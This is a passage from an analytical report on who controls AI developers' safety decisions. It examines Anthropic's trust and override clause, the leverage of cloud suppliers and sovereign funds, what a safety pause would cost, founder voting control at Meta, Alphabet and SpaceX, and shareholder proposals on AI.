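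Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that it will give up profit. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In its defence, Anthropic cites its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its choice not to build image and video generators. The Mythos decision is the better example. Anthropic says it avoided image and video products to save computing power for research and safety, but that could also have made commercial sense.

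Anthropic could afford a delay of some months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before the listing. Its cloud contracts come to around $450 billion over seven to ten years, an average of $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it must pay most of this even if it does not use the computing power. The June reserves alone would cover two to three years of these payments. Investors therefore cannot easily force the trust to give way by refusing new money, as they might at a startup that is running short. A falling share price, or the prospect of losing customers and staff to a rival, could put more pressure on Anthropic's directors.

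Anthropic has argued since 2023 that it would not repeat OpenAI's crisis. TIME reports that its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers who asked that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's structure differs from OpenAI's in that its trustees do not sit on the board, and the directors they elect can legally give weight to investors' interests. But no charter prevents Anthropic's founders and researchers from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

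The override clause would also give the founders a legal way to fight back. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei for insisting on a profitable but risky release, the other founders would probably want him back. Many shareholders would want the profit, so the founders might find the extra votes they needed fairly easily. If the founders instead wanted a delay and the trust's directors refused, the founders would need about as many extra votes, but from shareholders who stood to lose money. The clause therefore makes the trust easier to overrule when it is more cautious than the founders than when it is less cautious.

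Founder control is meant to be temporary, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But the employees' Class E shares expire along with the founders' Class F share, which would leave Class A with nearly all the votes that could count towards an override. If the override clause still exists by then and Class A holders can use it alone, the power to change the trust will return to investors.

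## Suppliers and sovereign funds as investors

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, a holding worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their shares carry no vote on general matters, and Microsoft cannot appoint any directors at OpenAI. These companies get their influence from contracts and from supplying computing power that few others can. Cash is usually the only thing a developer needs from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, but the developer may want more of it later.

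### How Amazon's money returns to Amazon

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 through convertible notes, which are debts that the lender can turn into shares at a price fixed in advance. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* gives that price as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 in November 2026, so each dollar lent at the lower price was worth about $40.

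Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services, the full amount of Amazon's first investment. It trains and runs its Claude models on computers rented from Amazon, partly using Amazon's Trainium chips, which it helps improve. Amazon sells access to Claude to its cloud customers, keeps a commission and passes the rest to Anthropic. Clubic reports that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. As Anthropic's revenue grows, Amazon's notes and shares in the company gain value, and Anthropic needs more computers, many of which it rents from Amazon.

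A funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May included another $5 billion from Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference. Most of the $110 billion is not profit, because Amazon has to build and power the computers. But even an illustrative 20% margin would bring in $22 billion. Amazon could therefore more than recover the $13 billion it invested, even if its Anthropic shares became worthless, as long as Anthropic kept paying.

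### Rights that come with the contracts

Most of what outsiders know about such contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships, and its staff published the results in January 2025. To protect trade secrets, the staff often do not say which partnership a finding concerns. They also describe the report as neither a legal nor an economic analysis. Two commissioners dissented from part of it (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

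One company had claimed publicly that it decided on its investment separately from the developer's cloud spending, but the documents suggested that several companies may see the two as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could rent the computers to someone else or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

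At least one partnership between a cloud company and an AI developer gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer. An investor with such rights could object to a safety delay before the developer's overseers had decided on it. Some cloud companies also received detailed information, including weekly revenue figures in one case. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information. An investor may therefore be better informed than the overseers.

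Several partnerships gave the cloud company a share of revenue. The cloud company earns this money on sales even if the developer makes no profit, so revenue sharing rewards an early release more directly than equity does. One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A clause like this could hinder a cautious launch, in which a developer first offers a model only where it can watch for misuse itself.

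Multiple partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data. Overseers who halt a project at the developer may not be able to halt it at a partner with such rights.

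### When influence counts as control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether such arrangements were mergers. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, or moves from that to a higher level of control. The deal must also meet a threshold based on UK turnover or market share.

The CMA closed all three cases without a full investigation. In September 2024, it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither threshold for merger review. In November 2024, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of its policy, so there was no new merger to review.

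The CMA's Microsoft decision supports the view that an investor can have influence without votes, because Microsoft could not elect OpenAI's directors throughout this period. But the CMA examined commercial policy, such as what OpenAI sells and to whom. Influence over commercial policy does not prove influence over safety decisions, though the two kinds of decision overlap when OpenAI considers whether to release a product.

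### Stakes and commitments in November 2026

Amazon could gain more from Anthropic than its 14.7% stake suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes. Amazon has chosen to keep a cap on conversions, which Clubic puts at 12%, so it holds the remaining notes as debt. The notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so their value rises with the share price. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate that Amazon's claim gained about $16.6 billion when the offering was priced at $83 instead of $74, the middle of the planned range.

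Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They received 313 million shares, about 2.4% of the company. Nvidia bought roughly 0.9% for $10 billion. It had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders, so Nvidia's total stake is presumably below 5%.

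The minimum spending figures in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which describes a confidential draft of the prospectus from September.

| Investor and developer | Stake | Votes | What the developer must buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | Cannot appoint directors; can vote to remove them | $250bn of cloud services, agreed October 2025 |
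| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted | None on general matters | At least $110bn by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% | None on general matters | At least $111.1bn by July 2033 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Presumably below 5% | Generally none | $31.4bn by May 2033 |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Presumably below 5% | Generally none | Rents Nvidia chips through other companies |

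These limits on voting may end when the current holders sell their shares. Anthropic's Class N stock generally becomes ordinary voting stock when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, the funds could vote, although the founders would keep their 50.1%.

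Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of them delayed a release and lost customers to the other, Microsoft would recover some of its loss. Microsoft is therefore a little like an index fund, but its stake in OpenAI is so much larger that it would still lose overall if OpenAI delayed a release.

### Why fixed commitments make a long pause expensive

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion because they come from different dates and cover different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that one estimate of $807 billion mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Of the $518 billion, $414 billion (about 80%) was for commitments that Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the computers.

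A bill that a company must pay in any case is not, strictly speaking, a cost of pausing. It raises the cost of a pause by removing a saving:

cost of a pause = lost revenue − spending avoided

If a pause loses a developer $10 billion in sales but lets it cancel $6 billion of computing, the pause costs it $4 billion. If the developer has to pay for the computing anyway, it loses the full $10 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $31 billion a year, so a six-month pause could leave it paying for about $15 billion of computing it might not need.

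The developer also needs cash to pay its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $67 billion in the third, so it is relying on growth to pay for these deals. If a pause held revenue at the third-quarter level, it would be $36 billion a year less than the deals cost, before salaries and other expenses. Anthropic's $132 billion of reserves in June would cover that gap for more than three years, but they would run out sooner if customers left during the pause.

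A short pause might cost much less than these figures suggest. Tom's Hardware found that serving customers took up at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply. If it stopped training new models, it could sell them some of the freed capacity. This would work only until rivals released clearly better models, so the commitments would make a two-year pause far more costly than a two-month one.

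Some contracts are also more flexible. As of September, Anthropic could cancel most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, with 90 days' notice. The agreement has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month. If those terms still apply, canceling would save $37 billion a year and roughly close the gap.

Directors would face the same bills whether Anthropic's trust or Amazon chose them. The contracts may even make suppliers more willing than the developer to accept a safety delay. In the earlier model, a supplier had an extra reason to oppose a delay because it might lose sales. Minimum payments remove much of that reason, because Google and Amazon get paid either way and the developer bears the cost.

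These figures do not support the claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that committed capital will prevent developers from slowing down, but each new commitment that Anthropic cannot cancel reduces how long it can afford to pause. Lenders may notice this before shareholders do. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. A long pause could make its borrowing more expensive.

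### Whether several rival suppliers solve the problem

A developer with one supplier is in a weak position. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warns that its business could suffer if a supplier cut off its computing power or raised the price.

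Having several suppliers makes such a threat less serious. If Amazon threatened to withdraw from Anthropic over a safety delay, Google would probably be glad to take the business. Anthropic says Claude was the first frontier model on all three of the largest cloud platforms. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that moves work between them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. It is also starting to lease chips directly and have other companies run the data centres. OpenAI has also become less dependent on a single supplier. Microsoft stopped being its exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, though it kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity until that October.

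Google might not be able to take on Anthropic's computing work quickly, however, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and Amazon remains its main cloud provider. But Amazon would also hurt itself by cutting Anthropic off, because its stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion at the offer price. In the documents the FTC studied, one cloud company was reassured that it could rent its computers to someone else, but that rent would not make up for a loss of that size.

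Rival suppliers compete to sell computing to Anthropic, but they all benefit when it buys more, and each tends to want its own long commitment. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that when Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock and to supply computing expected to exceed $20 billion. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from any one supplier's demands but adds to the payments that make a long pause expensive.

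### Sovereign wealth funds

Both of Singapore's state investors own part of Anthropic. GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion since 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, and Temasek joined the company's May 2026 funding round. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. MGX was also expected to help fund Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre plan, alongside OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Musk's xAI has taken money from MGX and from the state funds of Qatar and Oman.

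Anthropic was at first more reluctant to take money from the Gulf. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest block of shares.

In July 2025, WIRED reported on a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted the investments to be purely financial, giving the investors no say in the company. Qatar's fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX helped lead another in February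 2026.

Amodei also wrote that the prospect of money in future rounds could give these investors some soft power, even without formal rights, and make their later requests harder to refuse. Weiss describes this kind of informal control over startups. Amodei proposed that Anthropic raise what it could without accepting other conditions, and refuse if investors asked for more.

This kind of influence depends on how much the developer needs its next private funding round. Anthropic needs private funding less now that it has listed and can sell shares to the public. OpenAI was still raising private money in November 2026, so it is more exposed to this influence.

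In the model of a safety delay, a sovereign fund could support a delay or oppose it. Funds like GIC and Temasek own shares in many industries, so an AI disaster would damage their other investments, as it would an index fund's. But a state can also want things that ordinary shareholders don't, such as data centres on its territory or early access to models for its government. If a delay threatened those plans, the fund might push for speed even if caution would be better for its portfolio.

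### Whether an investor has changed a safety decision

Investors have changed who makes safety decisions. Microsoft helped bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and SoftBank's funding conditions contributed to the company's restructuring. It is harder to show that an investor changed a decision about a particular model. The FTC staff report was about competition, so it is unlikely to include such a case, and an investor who privately warned a developer about its next funding round would leave little evidence.

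OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had shown some users results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Microsoft, the board approved it afterwards.

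In this case, a strategic investor bypassed a safety review rather than pressing the developer to change its mind. The test was small, and the later approval suggests that the board might have allowed it anyway. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI also mattered little. It could run the test because it had a copy of the model, and a customer with the same access but no shares could have done the same. A developer could guard against this by giving its partner access to new models only after the review is complete.

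## Developers controlled by a founder or a parent company

Investors and suppliers can put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies need their money and computing power. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI are less exposed to such pressure because each is part of a company with large businesses besides AI, and one or two founders hold most of that company's votes. The founders can replace these developers' safety overseers, over whom outside investors have little power.

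### How a minority stake becomes a majority of votes

Many technology companies sell the public shares with one vote each and give their founders shares with ten. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one. The founder's part of the vote is

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) = 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*)

This exceeds one half once *e* passes 1/11, so about 9.1% of the company is enough to control it.

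Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual vote, lists 2.196 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls almost all of the ten-vote shares, which make up about 13.5% of Meta's stock. The formula gives him 60.9% of the votes, close to the 60.8% Meta reports. If any shares he sold became one-vote shares, he could sell almost a third of his holding and keep his voting majority.

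Google's parent, Alphabet, also has Class C shares, which carry no vote. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, so they have a majority only if they vote together. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* lists 5.438 billion Class C shares, and its *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) shows that Brin owns about 360 million of them. Including his ten-vote shares, he owns roughly 6% of the company. Alphabet pays its staff partly in Class C stock, which dilutes the founders' ownership but not their voting power.

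| Company | Founders | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% (April 2026) | 60.8% (April 2026) |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 12%, if Page owns as many Class C as ten-vote shares, as Brin does | 52.7% (April 2026) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% (before the June 2026 listing) | 85.1% (May 2026); over 82% after the listing |

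Fortune (2026) describes a letter from fund overseers that put Musk's stake in SpaceX at 42%. The 85.1% figure in investingLive (2026) comes from the company's first public filing, and the later figure in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) comes from an amended prospectus.

SpaceX has added a second protection by letting its ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote. The shares keep this right as long as even one of them exists, which the Council of Institutional Investors objected to in a letter to the company (CII, 2026). Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he sold enough stock, but whoever held SpaceX's last Class B share could still choose most of its board. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of directors through a similar arrangement, but its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

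### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to protect itself from its owner by contract. Before Google bought it in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which relays a report in the magazine *1843*. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under it, an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

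Google and DeepMind did not reveal who sat on this board, but it was rumoured to include all three of DeepMind's founders. If it did, the founders would have been reviewing their own work, so the board would have protected the public from that work much less effectively than it protected DeepMind from Google.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the options included a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Google reportedly thought independence made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

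The 2014 agreement seems to have given DeepMind little leverage in these talks, possibly because the ethics board's reported power covered a technology that did not yet exist, while DeepMind needed Google's money every year. DeepMind (2022) says its business includes research for other companies in the group. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

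This history is weak evidence that commercial shareholders undermine oversight. Alphabet's outside shareholders could not have outvoted Page and Brin, so they could not have forced the company to refuse. A simpler explanation is that an owner who pays for research wants to control it, even when its own investors have little power. Page's and Brin's views on the talks are not public, and both gave up their executive posts in 2019.

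Alphabet now reviews AI safety at several levels. Its managers and AI governance teams examine products before release. In October 2025, the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors, which helps oversee legal, operational and reputational risks, including, "as needed", those from AI. The full board has ultimate responsibility.

Shareholders complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties that same month, leaving a gap in its oversight of AI. The board replied that Alphabet needs broad categories because AI affects many kinds of risk. Broad duties are flexible, but they make it harder to say which director should have acted when something goes wrong. All of these reviewers are either Alphabet employees or directors whom Page and Brin can replace, so none has the independence from Google that DeepMind was reportedly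 promised.

### Who can overrule Zuckerberg at Meta

As a controlled company, Meta could legally have a board without a majority of independent directors, but it has chosen not to. Of the twelve directors nominated in 2026, all except Zuckerberg count as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

Those rules concern a director's ties to the company, and directors can meet them while having other reasons not to oppose its founder. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that recommends directors, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. Several other directors run companies that buy advertising from Meta. The board concluded that its directors' business relationships with Meta did not interfere with anyone's judgement. That may be right, but Zuckerberg's votes decide whether each director stays.

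Two of Meta's board committees deal with AI risk. The audit and privacy committee oversees whether products, including generative AI products, comply with the rules. The risk and strategy committee, which the board set up in June 2025, advises on balancing growth against risk and met twice that year. Meta does not list approving or halting a model among either committee's duties.

Meta's full board has more formal power, because the company's executives serve at its discretion. The directors could order Zuckerberg to delay a release or dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to elect a board that would reinstate him. They could therefore delay a release he wanted, but probably not for long. Shareholders who want faster growth also cannot replace him if he chooses to wait, as when Meta delayed a model in 2026.

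Oversight of privacy at Meta is stronger than oversight of AI because a regulator required it. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, members of the audit and privacy committee must meet additional independence requirements, and an outside assessor reviews Meta's privacy practices every two years. The committee oversees the choice of assessor and reads the assessments, so it does not have to rely only on executives' reports. Zuckerberg can still vote the committee's members off the board, but he cannot end the outside review by himself. A regulator could require similar oversight of dangerous AI capabilities.

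### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and listed on Nasdaq in June. SpaceX therefore now controls xAI's safety decisions, and Musk, its founder, is also its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, Musk controls the election of the whole board. Fortune reports that only holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds most of those shares. As the fund overseers' letter points out, he can be dismissed only if he votes for his own removal. SpaceX's directors therefore lack the power that OpenAI's directors used in 2023 to dismiss Altman, although that dismissal did not last. These rules give Musk and the directors he chooses the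 final decision on AI safety, as on everything else.

Shareholders also have fewer legal remedies than at most listed companies. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that SpaceX's filing requires some disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and restricts where shareholders can bring claims. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says that investors must also give up jury trials and class actions against the company, its leaders and its controlling shareholders. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets the company require shareholders to hold $1 million of stock or a 3% stake before they can put a proposal to a vote.

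If an AI accident halved SpaceX's share price, millions of small investors might have claims of only a few hundred dollars each. Few would pay for a lawsuit over that amount alone, and a ban on class actions would keep them from suing together. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public would learn less about what executives had known. But the same rules would protect Musk from investors angry about a costly safety delay.

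### The six questions at the three companies

Judged by how directors are appointed and removed, the boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have little independence from their founders. Page and Brin would have to agree before replacing an Alphabet director, a small safeguard that Meta and SpaceX lack.

Directors' pay also ties them to the share price. Most of Meta's returning outside directors received about $421,000 in stock for 2025, more than they received in cash, and new directors received at least $1.5 million. Alphabet requires its directors to own shares. These sums are modest for people who run large companies, and the directors may care more about staying on good terms with a powerful founder.

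The directors of Meta and Alphabet depend mainly on management for information. Alphabet's board can hire outside advisers without executives' permission, so it could commission its own tests of a model if it became suspicious. SpaceX's directors are likely to get their technical information mainly from the organisation that Musk runs.

The boards of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX can each legally stop a release, training or internal use, while the written power of OpenAI's safety committee covers only releases. But OpenAI's committee can use its power without fearing that the chief executive will vote its members out. Their directors have ordinary duties to the company and its shareholders, and no duty to balance those interests against a public benefit. Those duties may still let the directors favour safety, as Weiss argued about Delaware companies.

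### When founder control helps safety

Supporters of shares with extra votes usually say the shares let founders concentrate on the long term, while critics say they make founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026). Applied to AI, the supporters' argument is that a founder who fears a disaster can accept a year of lower profits without losing their job. This is a real advantage that the chief executive of an ordinary listed company may not have.

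But protection from investors leaves a developer as free to move quickly as to be cautious. Alphabet's board says its share structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets managers take "calculated risks" to maximise long-term returns. A founder can use the same freedom to spend heavily on a dangerous project that nervous shareholders would have stopped.

Extra votes also let a founder impose personal motives on the company, which an ordinary shareholder with the same stake could not do. In the model of a safety delay, a wish to beat a rival works like a supplier's side benefit, and it counts for more when the founder's stake is smaller. Zuckerberg bears only 13.5% of Meta's losses, so if being first were worth $1 billion of his own money to him, he would act as if a quick release earned Meta another $7.4 billion. If he would instead give up $1 billion to avoid being responsible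 for a disaster, he would act as if a delay earned Meta that amount. For Musk, with 42% of SpaceX, the figure in both cases would be about $2.4 billion.

The other problem is that nobody can correct the founder's mistakes. Suppose a model is dangerous and any one person has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. If seven people judge it independently and decide by majority, the chance of approval falls to about 13%. A real board would gain less, because directors who hear the same briefing would tend to make the same mistake. And a founder who understood the technology well enough to be wrong only 10% of the time would do better than the seven-person majority.

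The case for founder control depends on the founder being well informed and at least as careful as a board would be. Outsiders can't check either of these in advance, and the founder may change. Particle News reports that Musk's family can receive Class B shares, so his control could pass to someone today's investors know nothing about.

### Money from a parent and money from investors

A rich parent company can afford a delay. Meta made $83.3 billion in operating profit in 2025, so the $10 billion delay in the earlier example would have cost it about 12% of that year's profit, and it would not have had to persuade new investors to cover the loss. The same delay could be much more dangerous for an independent developer that is about to raise money, because investors might withdraw or demand changes to its board.

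Employees may also object less to a delay. Google's employees receive Alphabet shares, whose value depends on search, advertising and cloud services as well as AI. A postponed model would probably cost them a smaller part of their savings than it would have cost OpenAI's employees in 2023, when a share sale was approaching.

A subsidiary's only source of money is its parent. Anthropic can use competition between Amazon and Google to get better terms, whereas if Google refused DeepMind money, DeepMind could not seek it from another investor without Google's consent. A parent also has existing businesses to protect, which can make it more careful or less. An accident could drive customers away from Google's other products, but if Google released a model late, its search users could leave for a rival's chatbot.

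SpaceX needs outside money but remains under the control of its founder, Elon Musk. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising about $75 billion, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*. Musk's roughly 5.22 billion Class B shares carry about 94 times as many votes as all the shares in that sale. The buyers cannot replace him over a safety decision they consider too cautious or too reckless. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but that would matter to Musk only if SpaceX needed to raise money again or if he cared about the share price.

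## Shareholder proposals and investor coalitions on AI

Shareholders who cannot replace a founder can still put a request to a vote at the company's annual meeting, or join other investors in pressing for it privately. Pension funds, religious investors and fund managers with small stakes in many companies have tried both approaches on AI. Their results are a fairly direct test of the claim that broad ownership strengthens principles and standards.

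### How a shareholder proposal works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sets the rules for who can file a proposal at most American listed companies. Under the current thresholds, set in 2020, a shareholder can qualify by holding at least $2,000 worth of shares for three years or $25,000 worth for one year. The company must print the proposal, which can be up to 500 words long, in its proxy statement unless it has grounds to exclude it, such as that the proposal concerns the company's ordinary business.

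Most proposals ask the board for a report or a policy, and the vote is usually advisory. Directors can ignore even a majority vote, though shareholders may then vote against them at the next election. State law makes directors responsible for managing the company, so a proposal that ordered them to delay an AI model would probably be improper.

Until 2025, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement normally asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. On 17 November 2025, the SEC announced that it would stop giving this guidance. It would not object if a company claimed a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, according to The Daily Signal's *The Great Corporate Governance Realignment* (2026), an opinion piece that welcomes the retreat from social activism. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026)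 reports that shareholders filed about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before.

The change had a clear effect at Amazon. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how funds should vote. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026, and Meta tried to exclude none.

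The shareholder proposal rules do not yet help investors much at the two developers with mission controllers. OpenAI is unlisted, so nobody can use the rules there. At Anthropic, people who bought shares in the listing cannot file a proposal until they have held the shares for a year, and the founders can then outvote them.

### AI votes in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, the number of shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time, but their average support fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. The latest fall came from new proposals that received very little support. Investors' views probably changed little, because support for repeated requests was almost the same as before.

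The Alphabet figures below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and the others come from Glass Lewis. The last column gives estimated support among shareholders other than the founders.

| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 31–38% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 23–29% |
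| Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | 8.2% | 7.3% | 19–23% |
| Alphabet | Add AI to the audit committee's written duties | – | 3.7% | 9–12% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI's use of water | – | 1.5% | 4–5% |
| Meta | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Meta | Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | – | 6.9% | About 20% |
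| Amazon | Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | 20.1% | 18.4% | No founder majority |
| Amazon | Create an advisory council on AI that represents workers | – | 0.001% | No founder majority |

Amazon's shareholders had also rejected a 2025 proposal for stronger board oversight of AI's human rights risks, GeekWire reports.

### Removing the founders' votes

Suppose that a founder casts a fraction *F* of the votes and opposes a proposal that wins a fraction *s* of the total. All of its support must have come from other shareholders, so its support among them is

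*s* / (1 − *F*)

If a founder with 61% of the votes opposes a proposal that gets 10%, it had 10/39 of the other votes, or about 26%.

This still understates the support, because founders vote all their shares and some other shareholders don't vote. Holders of just over 92% of Meta's votes took part in the 2026 meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*, so Mark Zuckerberg's 60.8% of all votes made up about 66% of the votes at the meeting. The proposal on AI data won 10.2% of the votes at the meeting, which is 30% of the remaining 34%.

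Alphabet's figures are less certain because Larry Page and Sergey Brin don't own all of its ten-vote shares. If Page and Brin opposed the data proposal, it won 31% of the remaining votes. If every holder of ten-vote shares opposed it, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes, it won 38% of the remaining votes. The companies could remove this uncertainty by publishing results for each class of share. Meta's shareholders voted in 2026 on a proposal to publish such results, and Glass Lewis estimates that it had close to majority support after discounting the founder's extra votes.

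Before the correction, Amazon's shareholders appeared more than twice as supportive of the climate proposals as Alphabet's and Meta's. Without the founders' votes, support was roughly 20% at all three, so those votes account for nearly the whole difference.

Even without the founders' votes, none of the AI proposals would have come close to a majority. Outside shareholders have voted against these boards on other subjects. Proposals to give every share one vote won 31.1% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, which means that at least three-quarters of the votes cast by shareholders other than the founders supported them. Investors in these companies want more voting power, but most have not used the votes they already have to demand more information about AI.

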